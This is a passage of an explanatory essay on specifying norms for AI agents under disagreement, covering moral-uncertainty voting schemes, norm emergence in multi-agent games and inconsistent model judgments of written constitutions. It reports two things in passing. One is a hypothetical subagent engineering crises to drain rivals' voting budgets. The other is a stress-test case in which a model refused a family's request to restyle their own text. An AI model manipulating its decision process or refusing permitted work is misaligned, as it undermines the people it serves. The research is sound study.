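Engesser and Ciabattoni also show how to remove the conflict by rewriting both norms in terms of belief. The car should move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. The two norms never apply at the same time, so neither needs priority. When all the norms depend on the agent's own beliefs in this way, and the agent knows which norms apply, a fast translation turns the decision into a standard optimisation problem for which good software exists. They have not yet implemented the translation, and the logic has no operators for time, so it could not express "plate first".

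Rewritten norms also require a numerical judgement. In this logic an agent either rules something out or doesn't, but a car's cameras almost never provide enough evidence to rule out a cyclist completely, so the designer has to decide how small a probability counts as ruling one out.

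## When people disagree about what the norm is

The family that wanted both a clean hall and a quiet one agreed about its norms, but many households don't. Some members may want the plate on the table first, and others the bowl. A robot could then record "70% for the plate-first formula" for two different reasons.

### Two meanings of 70%

In one household, Grandmother alone decides how to set the table, and the robot is 70% sure that she wants the plate first. If she has a view, asking her will move that probability close to 0 or 100%. In another household, ten people share the table, and seven want the plate first while three want the bowl first. The robot can learn the exact split by asking, but no number of answers will turn the 70% into 100%, because the answers don't all come from one intended formula.

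A robot that confuses the second household with the first will become certain of something false. Suppose it assumes that there is one right formula and that each person reports it correctly 70% of the time, so it treats differing opinions as mistakes. If it starts with even odds, seven answers for the plate and three for the bowl bring the odds to (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, for the plate. In a canteen of 100 people with the same split, the odds become about 500 trillion to 1.

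It also does harm to treat uncertainty about one person's preference as if it were disagreement between people. In the shared household, the robot could put the plate first on seven evenings out of ten and the bowl first on the other three. On an average evening, 58% of the people would get their way (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if the plate always came first. The household might still prefer to take turns, because then nobody loses every time. If the robot did the same for Grandmother, it would cut its chance of pleasing her from 70% to 58% without benefiting anyone.

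The two meanings coincide when the robot serves one person at a time. If one of the ten, chosen at random, eats alone, there is a 70% chance they want the plate first, and asking will settle it. Evidence can also reduce a disagreement that rests on a factual mistake, for example if the three wrongly believe that plates scratch the table. In that case the evidence changes what people want, whereas Grandmother's answer only reveals it.

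A method for measuring ambiguity in written policies makes a similar distinction. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask each reader whether a policy permits a certain case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A reader who thinks that it permits the case scores 1, and one who thinks that it prohibits it scores 0. Someone who answers "no" to both questions scores 0.5. If the average score is *m*, the disagreement is 4*m*(1 − *m*), which runs from 0 to 1. This number splits exactly into a part due to individual readers' indecision and a part due to differences between readers. For ten readers:

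| Readers' scores | Average | Disagreement | From indecision | From differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven 1, three 0 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| four 1, six 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| ten 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two groups have the same average and total. More context might help the six undecided readers in the second group, but everyone in the first group has already decided.

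### Counting experts

When the candidate formulas come from different experts, Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage, which means satisfying as many of the formulas as possible. Their example is two culinary experts with strong but differing opinions. In effect, each expert approves of every trace that satisfies their formula, and the robot picks the trace with the most approvals.

Maximising coverage works well when a compromise exists. One side wants the bowl kept off the table until the plate is there, and the other wants the plate kept off until the bowl is there. Bringing both dishes at once on a tray satisfies both formulas, so an agent that maximises coverage will look for a tray.

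If there is no tray, the seven people get their way every evening. Maximum coverage doesn't account for how often the other three have lost or how much they mind. If seven people want peanut sauce and three want to ban peanuts because one of them has an allergy, the robot serves the sauce.

The criterion also counts formulas rather than people. Shah and colleagues define it over a set, so seven identical formulas would count as one, and the plate and the bowl would tie. If the probabilities in their test with conflicting goals (0.05, 0.15 and 0.8) were shares of a group of twenty, the agent trained for maximum coverage would satisfy four people and ignore sixteen. An expert who split one rule into five formulas would be counted five times.

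The designer can avoid both problems by listing one formula per person, duplicates included. If the weights are shares of people, expected satisfaction is then the maximum-coverage score divided by the number of people, so the two criteria always agree, though both still favor the majority over the minority.

### Voting instead of averaging

Averaging runs into another problem when the disagreement is about how good or bad things are, because people or theories may not measure this on a common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, or degree of belief. In one of their simulations, a runaway trolley is heading for a number of people, *X*:

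| Action | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man into its path | −1 | −4 |
| Divert it towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |

The utilitarian theory counts everyone who comes to harm. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing someone as especially bad. If *X* is 10 and the credences are equal, the average rewards are −2.5, −1.5 and −5, so the agent diverts the trolley. Multiplying the utilitarian rewards by 100 doesn't change how that theory ranks the actions, but pushing the man now has the highest average.

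Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, a principle they call Proportional Say. They picture the credence as the theory's share of an imagined electorate, and suggest it could come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. This mixes the two meanings of 70%, because a survey measures how many people hold a theory, and a designer may be nearly sure that a popular theory is false. Proportional influence is also easier to defend for people than for theories, because people can complain of unfair treatment, but an agent wrongs nobody by ignoring a false theory.

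Their first voting system, Nash voting, gives each theory a subagent with a fixed budget for the whole episode. At each step, the subagent votes for or against every action. It chooses the size of each vote, and the total size comes out of its budget. The agent multiplies each subagent's votes by its credence in that subagent's theory, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total. The subagents learn by playing against each other, each trying to maximize its own theory's reward.

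In a single trolley problem, every subagent spends its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence wins no matter how many lives are at stake. Diverting the trolley towards two people never wins, because it is neither theory's favourite. The stakes did affect the outcome when the agent faced two problems in a row and didn't know the stakes of the second, because the subagents saved some of their budget if little was at stake in the first. But training was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that a subagent might create crises to make its rivals spend their budgets, though they didn't test this.

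Their second system, variance voting, leaves no room for tactics. The program works out how much reward each theory expects from each action, subtracts the theory's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that all theories' votes have the same spread. If we treat the trolley problem with *X* = 10 as the only decision, the votes are:

| Action | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Total with equal credences |
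|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

The compromise now wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%.

The drawback is that an option no theory favors can change the outcome. Suppose the agent can only divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit ten. Diverting it, the utilitarian choice, wins if utilitarianism has a credence above 50%. Now suppose the agent also has a "doomsday" button, with a reward of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Neither theory favors pressing it, but most of the spread in the utilitarian votes now comes from opposing it. The agent then diverts the trolley only if utilitarianism has a credence of at least about 77%.

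Nash voting didn't have this problem in Ecoffet and Lehman's test, but some defect is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting system must let a single voter decide everything if it ignores irrelevant options and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another.

Variance voting is also harder to use with people than with theories, because a person can exaggerate in a questionnaire, while a program can calculate what a theory prefers. And because everyone's votes have the same overall spread, someone who cares deeply about every dinner has no more influence than someone who hardly cares.

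### How norms spread and die out

A group can also come to agree without voting, as people watch each other and adjust. Oldenburg and Tan tested this in their game with orchards and a river, using agents that infer norms from how others behave. Three agents started without norms and resampled which ones to follow every 15 steps.

Each of the 68 candidates starts at 5%, so an agent's first draw contains 3.4 norms on average. Suppose one of them is "don't move while facing east". The agent stands still and misses out on apples. The other agents can't explain this by self-interest, so they raise their probability for the norm. They then draw it more often themselves, which gives everyone more evidence for it.

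Oldenburg and Tan tracked two averages of the agents' beliefs. If one agent gives a norm a 95% probability and the other two give it 5%, the ordinary average is 35%, but the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, is only 13%. The geometric mean is high only when all three agents believe in the norm. For the norms that caught on, the ordinary average rose gradually, and then the geometric mean rose sharply as the last doubters became convinced.

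Many of the shared norms were useless. The most common ones apparently emerged in 8 of the 13 runs. They included a duty for one role to clean the river, but also two bans on moving at all when the river is very dirty. A ban on moving while facing east emerged in about six runs. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the built-in penalty for violating a norm. Agents incur it for violating any norm they believe in, useful or not, so they have no reason to abandon a useless one.

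The experiment in which newcomers replaced agents that died had six agents of staggered ages, two in each role. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations were not passed on reliably even when agents lived for 600 steps, although a learner in the earlier experiment had picked up most of them within 300 steps.

The difference is partly due to how many examples a newcomer sees. Everyone obeys the ban, so the newcomer can learn it from five others. Only cleaners have the duty to clean the river, so a new cleaner can learn it from only one other cleaner, and only when the river is dirty. That cleaner also sometimes turns back on the way to the river because its latest draw of norms leaves out the duty, and the newcomer takes this as evidence that the duty doesn't exist. The newcomer then cleans the river less often, so the next new cleaner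 sees even fewer examples.

### Is agreement evidence that a norm is right?

In Oldenburg and Tan's model, believing in a norm means predicting that all agents will nearly always comply with it. This prediction can be self-fulfilling. Once all three agents believe that nobody moves while facing east, nobody does, so their belief is correct. Convergence is therefore good evidence that a norm is in force. For a convention such as which side of the road to drive on, the correct norm is little more than the one people have converged on.

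People can agree on a norm that does no good, such as facing east. Oldenburg and Tan therefore also measured whether the five original norms helped. Groups that followed them collected more apples than groups without norms, and far fewer of their fields dried up.

Agreement is better evidence if people reach it independently. Suppose each person judges correctly 70% of the time whether a norm is a good one. If three people approve of it independently, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13. If two of them copied the first, the factor is only 2.3. Oldenburg and Tan's agents learn norms only from each other, and they never judge whether a norm is good.

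People's behavior can also hide their disagreement. If the three people who want the bowl first give in to the other seven, a robot watching them will see ten people put the plate first and count all ten as evidence for the rule. The robot will then put the plate first too, so a child who grows up with it will see eleven examples.

### One text, several readers

Writing a norm down doesn't necessarily end the disagreement, because readers can interpret the text differently. This matters for language models because developers train some of them using written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges which of two responses better follows a principle, and these judgements become training data.

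*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, reworded as requirements. Five open-weight models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the 56, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, including one to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

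Unanimity among five model judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently departed from the common reading 13% of the time, they would disagree in half of the conversations. But for them to disagree in 85% of conversations, each would have to depart from it about a third of the time.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for difficult cases on purpose. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered them, and in more than 70,000 cases the answers diverged substantially. Three models then judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models:

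| Judge | Responses flagged as problematic |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% |
| o3 | 35.5% |

Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. If they had flagged responses at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 52%, so their agreement was a little over two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

In one case, a model wrote a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change at a parent's request. o3 found no falsehoods in it and accepted it, but Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. In another case, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini defended the refusal as in the user's interest, while Claude judged that the family could do what it liked with its own text. No judge was the strictest in every case.

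Some of this disagreement may just be inconsistency. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had six models decide which of two responses a principle favoured. When two models both thought the principle applied, they agreed 72% of the time. But a model that repeated the task agreed with its own earlier answer only 80.5% of the time. So about 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement would occur even with a single model, and only about eight come from differences between models.

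A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. Clifford and colleagues compared giving a model the whole list with taking a majority vote over the verdicts on each principle. The two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time.

### Making readers agree

He and colleagues tried two remedies from law. The first was to tell all five models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tested 12 such strategies on the five most disputed rules. The models generally disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no instructions, but only a few strategies reduced disagreement over the rule about humanity's benefit.

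The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and another model applied each of them using all 12 strategies. He and colleagues kept wordings on which the strategies agreed. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all 12 verdicts are the same and 1 if they split evenly:

| The response must … | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| oppose torture and slavery | 0.265 | 0.027 |
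| respect privacy, property and reputation | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first rule changed from "discourage and oppose" torture to "not promote or condone" it. A soup recipe arguably breaks the old rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly follows the new one. Most chatbot conversations don't involve torture, so much of the improvement may come from cases like this rather than hard ones. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

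Clifford and colleagues also had models rewrite principles, using examples where each principle had succeeded or failed. Agreement between the two ways of combining principles rose from 73% to 78%, but agreement between different models barely changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest using disputed cases to find the passages that need a clearer definition or another example. Some of their cases instead require a decision about which of two conflicting principles takes priority. For example, under the Model Spec, models should assume that users mean well, but also withhold dangerous information.

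Drafters sometimes choose vague words on purpose, hoping that people who disagree can all support the text. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues found no sign that this works. In four online discussions in Taiwan and Austria, vaguer statements did not win more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment, vaguer statements drew fewer strong agreements and more lukewarm ones, while opposition hardly changed. However, the ambiguity scores for these texts came from simulated readers. In the one comparison with real people, on 20 policies about campus speech, the simulated and human scores correlated at only 0.48.

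*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing written principles with human decisions on example cases, drawn from a range of contexts and cultures. This would give models more guidance than the principles alone. But people from different cultures may decide the same case differently, and the designer would then have to choose one decision, take a vote or record the disagreement.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns against letting a model make that choice unnoticed. One of its examples is an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". A judge asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. The model's answer can look like a fact about English, even though the two sides were in court because they read the word differently.
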